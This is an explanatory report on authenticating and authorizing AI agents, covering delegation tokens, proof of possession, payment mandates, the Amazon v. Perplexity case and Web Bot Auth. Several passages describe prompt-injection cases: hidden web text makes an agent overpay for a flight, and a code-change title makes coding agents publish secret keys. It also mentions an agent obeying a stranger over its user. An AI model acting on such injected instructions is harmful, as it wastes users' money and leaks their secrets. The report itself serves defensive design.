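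Passwords and keys also tend to grant far more access than a task needs. The agent with the airline password can cancel other trips or spend the user's loyalty points. NIST warns that an agent may try several routes to a goal, using whatever access it finds, and could delete a whole dataset in the process. An agent that runs under the user's account on a laptop can likewise open every file the user can. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine with access to only a few files and programs.

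NIST expects that having the user approve every step will fail as a remedy if the requests come too often. It compares the problem to an attack in which thieves send so many login prompts to a victim's phone that the victim eventually accepts one. People who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. Requests can also bring back the original problem, because MCP lets a tool server or agent ask the user for more information during a task, and someone could misuse that feature to ask for a password.

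NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Companies can do much of this with existing standards, because they control both the agents and the systems the agents use. An airline, by contrast, has little control over which agents its customers choose, and NIST accepts that customers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

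### Three tokens for one task

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a credential of this kind. It is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions the agent is using. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a website learn who has logged in. Many people know OpenID Connect from buttons that let them log in to one site with an account from another. The company that handles the login is called the OpenID provider.

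The design uses three tokens:

| Token | Who creates it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider, at login | Information about the user, as in an everyday login |
| Agent-ID token | The login system, once the user has registered the agent | The agent's identifier and, if wanted, its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, with a digital signature | References to the other two tokens, the permissions granted and the conditions for ending them |

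The references can be hashes, which are short strings computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string. By including the hashes of both identity tokens, the user ties the grant to one person and one agent, so another agent cannot attach the grant to itself.

The flight booking would go through the following steps:

1. The user logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues the ID token.
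2. The user registers the travel agent with the provider. The agent's vendor can do this automatically when the user creates the agent.
3. The user signs a delegation token that allows the agent to book one return flight with a certain airline for up to $600, until six o'clock on Friday.
4. The agent finds a flight for $540 and sends the airline its request with the tokens.
5. The airline checks the signatures, compares the hashes with the two identity tokens, and confirms that the grant is still valid and covers a $540 flight.
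6. The airline makes the booking and records the names of both the user and the agent.

If the agent requests a $750 flight instead, the airline refuses, even though every signature is genuine. The airline enforces the token's limit in ordinary software, whereas a limit written in the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than $600", would hold only as long as the model followed it. South and colleagues would also keep the card number with the booking service, so the agent never has it.

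A token can also list an agent's limits. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having all the doctor's abilities and sends it a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning that nobody notices. If the agent's token had listed its limits, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

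The grant for the flight expires on Friday evening. If the user cancels the trip on Wednesday, they have to revoke the grant. The token can contain an address where services can check whether the grant has been revoked, but an airline that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token for two more days. One-hour tokens would shorten that gap. However, a long task can outlast its token, as South notes in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, and the agent then needs a way to renew the token without gaining extra authority.

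### Turning instructions into limits

A price limit is easy to write as a rule, but many instructions are vaguer. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files, databases and websites, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably enforce a resource limit, such as making a folder read-only, even if someone tricks the model. Listing every action that drafting a report may involve is much harder, so South and colleagues recommend resource limits as the foundation.

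South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's wishes into rules. For example, a user might let an agent read and write in the folders for one project but keep it out of anything financial. The model would list the permitted and forbidden folders, and the user would correct and approve the list. But the model may misunderstand the request, and the user may approve the list without reading it. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work, but they say firmly that plain-language instructions alone are too imprecise to serve as a security rule, since people may disagree about what counts as a "private email".

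The design also weakens privacy, because the OpenID provider may be able to log which services a user's agents visit. An alternative is the verifiable credential, a signed statement that the holder keeps and can show in part. It could let the user prove to the airline that a real person authorised the agent without disclosing everything the provider knows about that person. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two approaches to work best for now, because OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens, and verifiable credentials would need more work to match it.

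### Proof of possession

Proof of possession stops a thief from using a copied access token by tying the token to a private key that the agent never sends. NIST recommends a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works as follows:

1. The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key. The login system puts a hash of the public key into the token.
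3. For each later request, the software signs a short statement containing the address it is contacting, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the hash in the token, and confirms that the statement is recent and fits the request.

A thief who finds the token in a log file can send it, but the service refuses the request because the thief lacks the key needed to produce the signed statement in the third step. A thief who intercepts a complete request also gets one signed statement, but it works only for a short time and only for the same type of request to the same address. The service can block this reuse too by remembering the unique numbers it has already seen.

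With this protection, a thief needs the private key as well as the token. If the key sits in an ordinary file, malicious software on the same machine can copy both. Ganesan therefore proposes storing agents' keys in secure hardware, which signs messages without releasing the key. Many phones and laptops already contain such hardware for passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on some websites. Passkeys don't suit agents because a person has to touch a sensor or unlock the device each time.

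In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator controls the keys, and the agent has to request every signature from it. The user first signs a "mandate" that states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take there, which of those actions need fresh approval, and when the permission ends. The user can sign it with an ordinary passkey, so no new device is needed. The authenticator checks each request against the mandate before signing. For a risky action, such as publishing a software package, it first sends a summary to the user's phone, and the user's approval covers only that action.

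The authenticator also makes fake websites less dangerous. A message might lead the model to log in at an address that imitates the airline's. But the program that runs the agent, not the model, gives the authenticator the address the connection has actually reached. The agent has no key for the fake address, so it has no credential to present there.

Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design, and has argued for its security but not tested it. Malicious software running under the same user account could ask the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched, but on some operating systems it cannot reliably identify them. The analysis also excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine. Still, the design would have made the credentials collected by the malicious Nx packages far less useful, since a copied token would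 not have worked elsewhere.

### When one agent passes work to another

The travel agent, A, may hand the booking to a specialist flight agent, B, which in turn asks a third agent, C, to look up fares. C doesn't need the user's calendar or money. Each grant should therefore be narrower than the one before it:

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to A | Read calendar, search fares, book one flight | $600 | Friday, 18:00 |
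| A to B | Search fares, book one flight | $600 | Thursday, 18:00 |
| B to C | Search fares | None allowed | Today, 15:00 |

Each party signs its grant and includes the key of the agent that receives it. When C contacts the airline, the airline can follow the signatures from C back to the user and check that C holds the last key. C may do only what all three grants allow, and only until the earliest of their end times. Here, C may search fares until three o'clock. If B had mistakenly written "read calendar" into C's grant, C would still have no access to the calendar, because B did not have that access itself.

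Ganesan applies this rule to services, actions and end times, and adds that no agent in the chain may store its key less securely than the first grant requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys other systems that build the narrowing into the token itself, so that its holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. Some of these systems use a language model to choose the permissions for each task. The cryptography then prevents C from widening its grant, but it does not prevent the model from granting C too much at the start.

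Delegated spending can exceed the original limit even if no single grant does. Suppose A can spend up to $600 and gives B permission to spend up to $600 on a flight and a hotel agent permission to spend up to $600 on a room. Together, the two agents could spend $1,200. A could divide the money in advance, for example $400 for the flight and $200 for the hotel. This would keep the total within $600, but B could not buy a $450 flight even if the hotel cost only $100. Alternatively, every seller could check each purchase against a shared running total, which someone would have to keep.

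Revocation also becomes harder. If the user withdraws A's grant, B and C should lose the authority that came through A, but B may already be halfway through a booking, and C may also be working for the user's expense agent under a separate grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that handles overlapping grants by treating them as links in a network. C loses the link through A but can keep working if another valid path connects it to someone entitled to authorise it.

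OAuth covers part of this. Its token-exchange standard lets an agent trade one token for another that names both the agent now acting and the person it serves. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, services should not base access on that list. OAuth also relies on a login system that both sides trust. A single company usually has one, but if A, B and C belong to three companies, they may not share one. South also finds no clear mechanism for ensuring that authority shrinks at each step.

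### Deciding which agents may make contact

Agents that work together need protection from thieves, and each also needs proof of whom the other represents. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer's agent. An impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and an insurer that could not verify the sender might reject genuine ones.

SAGA, a security architecture for systems of agents, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for what the caller then requests. Owners register their agents with a central provider and set rules about who may contact them. For example, the user might let the airline's agent contact the travel agent about schedule changes. The airline's agent would still need separate authorization to access the user's calendar. A stranger's agent would be unable to send any request.

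A rule of this kind would have helped Ash, the agent that obeyed a stranger because of a display name, since the program enforcing the rule would have checked a credential before the model read anything. But all the agents and their owners have to trust the provider, and an attacker who gained control of it could change who may contact whom.

### How far the standards have got

NIST began asking how to standardise agent identity and authorization in February 2026. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) consists largely of questions, such as how companies might identify agents and how AI agents differ from other software agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses.

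The August post drew on those comments to describe bad practice and announced that principles for sound design would follow. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, set out those principles on 27 October. Neither blog post is binding. NIST also plans formal publications and an online collection of resources.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes that each agent receive a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts such as the signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity and those facts again at every critical operation. If someone altered the agent's code during a task, the next check would fail and the company could isolate the agent.

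The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has finished some of the necessary parts and is still working on others:

| Standard or draft | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Ties a token to a key | Finished |
| Token exchange | Names both the user and the acting agent | Finished |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes permissions in detail, such as an amount and a payee | Finished |
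| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login system vouch for its staff at another service | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the limits of a request from one system to the next | In development |
| WIMSE | Identifies running software across several systems | In development |

A company can already use some of the unfinished work. Ganesan notes that providers of company login systems have adopted the Identity Assertion grant for agents, and that MCP uses it where a company manages access centrally. The company then decides which applications an agent may reach, so employees needn't approve each one. But the grant depends on the employee's login and gives the other service no information about how the agent protects its key.

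Work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage. Sharif's Internet-Draft defines an agent as software that carries out tasks for a principal without a human continuously supervising each action, and it bases the agent's authority on delegation from the principal. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one is an individual's proposal that doesn't represent agreement within the IETF.

Some researchers doubt that extending existing standards will be enough. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth, OpenID Connect and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents, because they were designed for human users and unchanging machines. NIST, by contrast, expects future protocols to build on the current ones. The flight example supports NIST's view when one user authorises one agent, since finished standards provide ways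 to name both parties, state the price limit and make a stolen token useless. The critics have a stronger case when the work passes through agents from several companies, because no finished standard makes each grant narrower than the one before it or tracks the agents' combined spending.

### Paying for one exact purchase

A payment may be hard to reverse, whereas an agent that reads the wrong calendar can often try again. The seller, the bank and the user also want proof of what the user agreed to, for different reasons. The seller wants to be sure of getting paid, the bank wants to know whether the transaction is fraudulent, and the user wants to pay only for what they asked for.

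Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this proof with signed mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants and under what conditions. A cart mandate records the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, helps sellers recognise agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests to the seller's website, and the seller checks the signature against a published key. The signature covers the seller's address, the time and a single-use number, so another seller cannot reuse it.

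With both protocols in place, the flight purchase might go like this:

1. The user signs an intent mandate for a return flight on certain dates for up to $600, and then goes to a meeting.
2. The agent visits the airline's website and signs its request. The airline confirms that Visa has approved the agent and that the signature is recent and made for this airline.
3. The airline offers a flight for $540. The agent compares the offer with the intent mandate and prepares a cart mandate for that flight at that price.
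4. The bank and the card network receive the payment mandate, learn that an agent made the purchase while the user was away, and decide whether to approve the payment.

If the user had stayed, they would have seen the $540 offer and signed the cart mandate themselves. That would have been stronger evidence of consent, but they would have had to wait for the agent to find a flight.

A purchase approval with a genuine signature can still be charged twice. Suppose the airline's confirmation gets lost and the agent sends the same signed approval again. If the payment system treats it as a new purchase, the user pays $1,080 for two tickets. A dishonest seller could also resubmit the approval on purpose. To prevent such a replay, someone has to record that the approval has been used.

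*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways a valid approval can lead to a wrong payment. The payee's account may change after a person has approved an invoice. A manager's authority may have ended since the agent received its instructions. Two requests can also exceed a limit if they arrive together. If the user's budget is $600 and two agents each try to spend $400, both may read the balance before either has paid, see enough money, and together spend $800.

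The authors are executives of ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment technology, and they propose its system as the solution. For each payment, the system would do the following:

1. It computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount and the currency.
2. It checks whether the agent's principal still has the authority to make this payment.
3. It reserves the money from the budget before giving permission. After the first $400 reservation only $200 is left, so the second request fails.
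4. It issues a credential that works once, for this transaction only.
5. The payment system accepts the credential, marks it as used and makes the payment.

If someone changes the payee's account after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. If someone sends the same credential again, the payment system detects the reuse. The agent can propose payments, but it never has the card number and can't give final authorization.

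The scheme works only if the payment system refuses every agent payment that lacks such a credential. If the agent can also pay with a stored card number, it can bypass all five steps. Checking current authority for every small purchase takes time, so Blackburn and colleagues let low-risk payments rely on a recent saved result and require a live check for risky ones. The agent can pay within its limits without asking anyone, but a person has to approve the exact transaction if the payee is new, the amount is above the limit or the payment cannot be reversed. This should produce fewer requests than requiring approval for every payment, so the person is more likely to read them.

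### Valid credentials and a deceived agent

None of these checks establishes whether the agent has understood its task or been tricked. Suppose the airline sells a suitable flight for $310, but a travel website contains hidden text telling agents that only the $595 fare is still available. The agent believes this and buys the more expensive ticket. The delegation token is genuine, the agent holds the right key, the price is below $600, and the payment credential matches the transaction. The airline therefore has no reason to refuse the purchase, and the user overpays by $285.

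Checking the agent's code again at every critical operation, as the Coalition for Secure AI proposes, would not reveal the problem either. The hidden text misled the model without altering it or the agent's code.

Ganesan describes a real case in which someone put instructions for AI agents in the title of a proposed code change. Several coding agents that ran automatically on such proposals followed the instructions and published secret keys they could access. With the authenticator, the agents would have had no keys to publish. But Ganesan accepts that a deceived agent could still misuse any service its mandate allows. For example, an attacker who takes control of an agent with permission to edit code in ten projects can damage all of them.

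The limits in a grant therefore matter even when nobody steals anything. The user in the flight example could have lost at most $600, but giving the agent a card number would have put far more at risk. Narrow grants also have a drawback, because an agent allowed to use only one airline cannot book a cheaper flight with another.

An agent can also exceed its purpose without any attacker. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a chosen recipient. It needs permission to read the records, pass them to an outside service for processing, share the draft with a reviewing agent and send the final version. Permission for one step doesn't include the next. If the user grants general permission to read files and send email, the assistant can send the raw records to the outside service, and each system involved will accept its credentials. To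 prevent this, the systems would have to track where the data came from and check whether it may go to that recipient.

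## Amazon v. Perplexity and Web Bot Auth: whether an agent must identify itself to a website

An agent that shops through its user's login looks like the user to the shop. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped this way without identifying itself. Perplexity has so far won on appeal, but the courts have not decided whether an agent must identify itself. Web Bot Auth, a protocol still in development, would give operators a reliable way to identify their agents if they want to.

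### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A user logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product, such as a phone charger. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

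Perplexity doesn't need a customer's password for its agent to use their Amazon account. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork by a former Mozilla developer, explains that the agent only has to work in the customer's browser session. Amazon then receives the agent's requests from the customer's computer, under the customer's login.

In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of what followed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents off Amazon until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within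 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply.

### What each company argued

Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so the agent looked like a person shopping with Chrome. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, which Amazon said was necessary to make sure they didn't endanger its customers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

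Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* quotes Perplexity's reply in a blog post: "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." Perplexity argued that the Assistant visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that the site may not discriminate against people for their choice of AI. Shopifreaks disagreed, arguing that any shop may decide which software to admit.

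Comet's use of Chrome's string is less damning than it sounds. Educated Guesswork explains that many websites withhold features from browsers whose names they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the names of established ones to make pages work. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". Compatibility is a good reason for Comet to have started with Chrome's string, but it doesn't explain why Perplexity gave Amazon no other sign of the agent after Amazon had asked for one.

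Amazon also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet with instructions hidden in web content. A dishonest seller might, for example, put them in a product photo to make the agent buy the wrong item or post a fake review. Identifying the agent wouldn't prevent this, but it would let Amazon take precautions, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase. Educated Guesswork considers these attacks a real danger but no worse than the security flaws researchers regularly find in ordinary browsers, and doubts that they alone explain the lawsuit.

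Both companies also have money at stake. Sellers pay Amazon to show "sponsored" products high on the page, and an agent can ignore them. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes this potential loss of advertising as central to the dispute, and notes that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Help Me Decide, still requires a person to look at the site. Kaba replies that Amazon's recommendations help customers, and that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Kaba adds that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect shopping histories and payment details.

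Amazon's security concerns could be valid even though it also has an interest in advertising. But if Amazon identified agents and then refused all but its own, however safe the others were, security would be a poor explanation for the policy.

### The rulings so far

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), to win under the CFAA Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

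In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. A customer's consent was therefore not enough. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there.

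The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the customer used this tool from their own computer, the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

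Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed how it navigated the site, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Amazon could also point to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held a company liable for entering Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it by letter to stop. Amazon had taken the same two steps against Perplexity. The judges said that case was different because here the users were the ones entering the site.

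The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

An August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court. Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

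### What the courts have left open

Since the judges found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they didn't need to decide whether a customer's permission can replace Amazon's. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Amazon might therefore act against customers who use agents, for instance by closing their accounts.

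Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company does to help its users. If it does too much, a court may treat the company as the one acting, but nobody yet knows how much is too much. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a lawsuit against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. "Buy with Pro" would probably also have been harder to defend than Comet, because Perplexity managed the accounts that placed the orders.

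The case combines three questions that can have different answers:

| Question | Amazon's position | Perplexity's position | After the August ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a customer let an agent act in their account? | Only if the agent follows Amazon's conditions | Yes, with all the customer's rights | Amazon may still set terms for its customers |
| Must the agent disclose that it is an agent? | Yes | No | Undecided |
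| May the site refuse the agent? | Yes | No | The hacking laws probably don't help Amazon here, but other claims remain open |

A bank, for example, lets a customer delegate the management of an account but requires the delegate to give their name. A shop might likewise require agents to disclose themselves and then admit all of them. The ruling only lifts an order against Perplexity. It does not oblige Amazon to serve Comet, so Amazon can still try to detect and block the agent.

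Perplexity had little reason to label its agent if Amazon would use the label to block it. A site that blocks every agent that identifies itself will get only agents that hide what they are. To get agents to identify themselves, the site has to offer something in return. Amazon could, for instance, let identified agents search and fill a basket but ask the customer to approve the payment. Amazon would then know which orders an agent had prepared, and the customer would keep most of the convenience.

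### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

An agent that wants to identify itself to a website has no good way to do so with older methods. Anyone can copy a user-agent string. A network address is also unreliable because it may reveal only the cloud company that rents it out. An agent could agree on a secret key with each website, but this is impractical because it may visit millions of them.

In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose digital signatures instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites by filtering their incoming traffic, and Major works at Google. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, puts the signature in separate request headers, so an agent like Comet could identify itself and still keep Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display properly.

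Suppose an agent whose operator owns the domain agent.example wants to read a product page at shop.example:

1. The operator generates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. The agent writes its request for the page and signs the fields in the table below with the private key. It then adds three headers, one with the signature, one with the list of signed fields and one with the operator's domain.
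3. The shop reads the domain. If it doesn't already have the operator's key, it fetches the file from agent.example over an encrypted connection.
4. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against the public key. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. The shop logs the visit under agent.example and applies whatever rule it has for that operator, such as a limit of 60 pages a minute.

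| Signed field | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | The site that should receive the request | shop.example |
| signature-agent | Where to find the operator's public key | agent.example |
| created | When the agent signed | 12:00 |
| expires | When the signature stops being valid | 12:01 |
| keyid | Which of the operator's keys to use | A hash of the public key |
| tag | Which protocol the signature belongs to | web-bot-auth |

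These fields are the minimum, and they don't include the page, the type of request or its contents. Anyone who copied the headers from the request for the product page could attach them to a different request to the same shop until 12:01. Meunier and Major recommend that agents also sign the page's path and the type of request. To protect the details of an order, such as the quantity, the agent must also add and sign a hash of the request's contents. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which would be far too long for a signature that could be attached to any request to a shop.

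In October 2025, Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, feared the method might not be secure enough. They suggested tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft doesn't do this. Its signatures can pass through intermediaries, such as a filtering service in front of the shop, and the shop can still check them.

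### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed those parts of the request holds the private key matching a public key published at agent.example. If the shop already knows which company owns the domain, it also learns which operator sent the agent. If not, it can only recognise the same party when it returns. An operator with a bad record can start again with a new domain, much as a Moltbook user could register a new agent, though a domain usually costs some money. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

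The signature doesn't show whether the agent has good intentions, whether anyone authorised the request, or which user the agent serves. Meunier and Major advise against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track them. On Amazon, the login would still identify the customer, and the signature would identify the company whose agent was using the login. If the customer later disputed an order, Amazon could tell that an agent had placed it, but would need a delegated credential to check what the customer had allowed.

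Signing Comet's requests is also difficult in practice because the browser runs on users' own computers. If every copy contained Perplexity's private key, someone would soon extract it and sign requests in Perplexity's name. Perplexity could avoid this by producing the signatures on its servers, which already send the Assistant its instructions. It would then sign the agent's clicks but not the customer's own clicks in the same browser.

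A stolen key is hard to cancel. The operator can remove it from the published file, but websites that saved a copy of the file may accept the key until they refresh their copy.

Web Bot Auth would not have resolved Amazon's complaint without Perplexity's cooperation. It can stop a stranger from posing as Comet, but Amazon objected that Comet wouldn't identify itself. Most web requests carry no signature, so Amazon couldn't treat an unsigned one as a sign of a hidden agent. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, a program or someone trying to avoid detection.

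### Adoption and the state of the draft

Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures in its firewall and its tools for managing automated traffic, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute but doesn't check the single-use numbers that would let it detect a repeated request. Programmers can use free reference software in two languages. Ulas Kirazci, an Amazon employee, co-wrote a companion proposal, so at least some people at Amazon are working on ways for agents to identify themselves.

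The protocol is not yet a standard. The IETF formed a working group for it, which planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. But the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group accepted Meunier and Major's text as a working group draft only on 1 September. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it, and its details may still change. Earlier versions, for example, used a different format for the operator's address, which some deployed agents still use.

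### The case for signed identification

Websites have good reasons to want signatures. An agent can load pages much faster than a person, and its operator can get around a limit on requests from each network address by spreading them across thousands of addresses. A limit on requests from each verified operator would prevent this, as long as the operator signed all its requests under one domain.

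Sites can also apply different rules to different operators. A newspaper might let a search engine's program read every article but allow an AI company's program to read only headlines. The AI company could get around a check of user-agent strings by putting the search engine's name in its own, but to forge a signature it would need the search engine's private key. Signatures also benefit honest operators, because a site is less likely to blame them for an impostor's behaviour.

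Signatures may even help small operators. An agent's operator needs its own block of addresses to identify itself by network address. Meunier and Major describe these blocks as expensive and slow to obtain, and a previous owner may have left them with a bad reputation. Signing requires a domain and a pair of keys, which are much cheaper.

### Discrimination and control by intermediaries

Critics worry that once a site can reliably recognise each company's agents, it can more easily exclude a competitor's. Browser makers faced the same problem and copied one another's user-agent strings to avoid being excluded. A site may also add an established operator to its list of approved agents before it notices a new one that behaves the same way and has an equally valid signature.

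Because the checking requires software and upkeep, many websites would also leave it to a service such as Cloudflare, which can store each operator's key once for all its customers. But if thousands of sites accept the same list of approved agents, whoever keeps the list can shut an operator out of much of the web. Web Bot Auth doesn't require such a list, since any site can fetch an operator's key directly from the operator's domain. The danger therefore comes from how sites choose to use the protocol, and better cryptography won't remove it.

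Several civil-liberties and open-web groups supported Perplexity in the lawsuit. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The groups' concern extends beyond shopping. For example, a journalist who uses a program to check whether a shop charges some customers more than others may have good reason not to identify it, since the shop could show the program different prices.

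Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and advise operators who don't want to identify themselves to use something else. Two other proposals, PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication, would let an agent prove its good standing without revealing who it is.

### Whether knowing who is asking settles whether to admit them

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the new identity systems will let a website identify a visitor but won't settle whether to admit it. In the shop example, suppose one agent from agent.example compares the prices of three chargers for a customer, while another from the same operator copies every review on the site for a competitor. The shop would probably want to admit the first agent and refuse the second, but both send requests with valid signatures from agent.example.

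The companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), partly addresses this by letting operators publish a card that states who they are, what their agents are for and how many requests to expect. But operators write their own cards, so a dishonest operator can describe a copying program as a shopping assistant.

The shop can learn more from what the agent does. If an agent's card lists its purpose as comparing prices but it has opened 40,000 review pages, the shop can easily see the mismatch. It could notice this without a signature, but it would struggle to connect the visits if they came from many addresses. A signature lets the shop slow down or block that operator's agents and contact the operator. The shop still has to decide whether to punish the operator's other users, such as the customer comparing chargers, for a request they didn't make.

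## PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication: proving good standing without revealing identity

A website can limit each agent's usage without knowing whose agent it is. Two proposals from the summer of 2026, PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication, would let an agent prove that it is within a site's limits without revealing who its user or operator is. Neither is in use yet.

### What an agent's requests reveal about its user

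Someone who visits several airline websites reveals little more than an interest in flying. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares this with a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's requests can reveal what its user wants, can afford and is hiding.

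No single company needs all of this information. But if the agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three can compare records and conclude that one customer is ill and looking for work. Companies already track people across websites, and Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents will make such tracking easier and more revealing.

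Web Bot Auth, whose signatures identify an agent's operator, avoids some of this because many users share one operator. It protects people who run their own agents much less, because the operator's domain is then their own.

Flanagan doesn't oppose identifying agents in general and considers liability perhaps the best reason to do it, but points out that for some purposes a service needs no identity.

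### PACT: a limit on requests instead of a name

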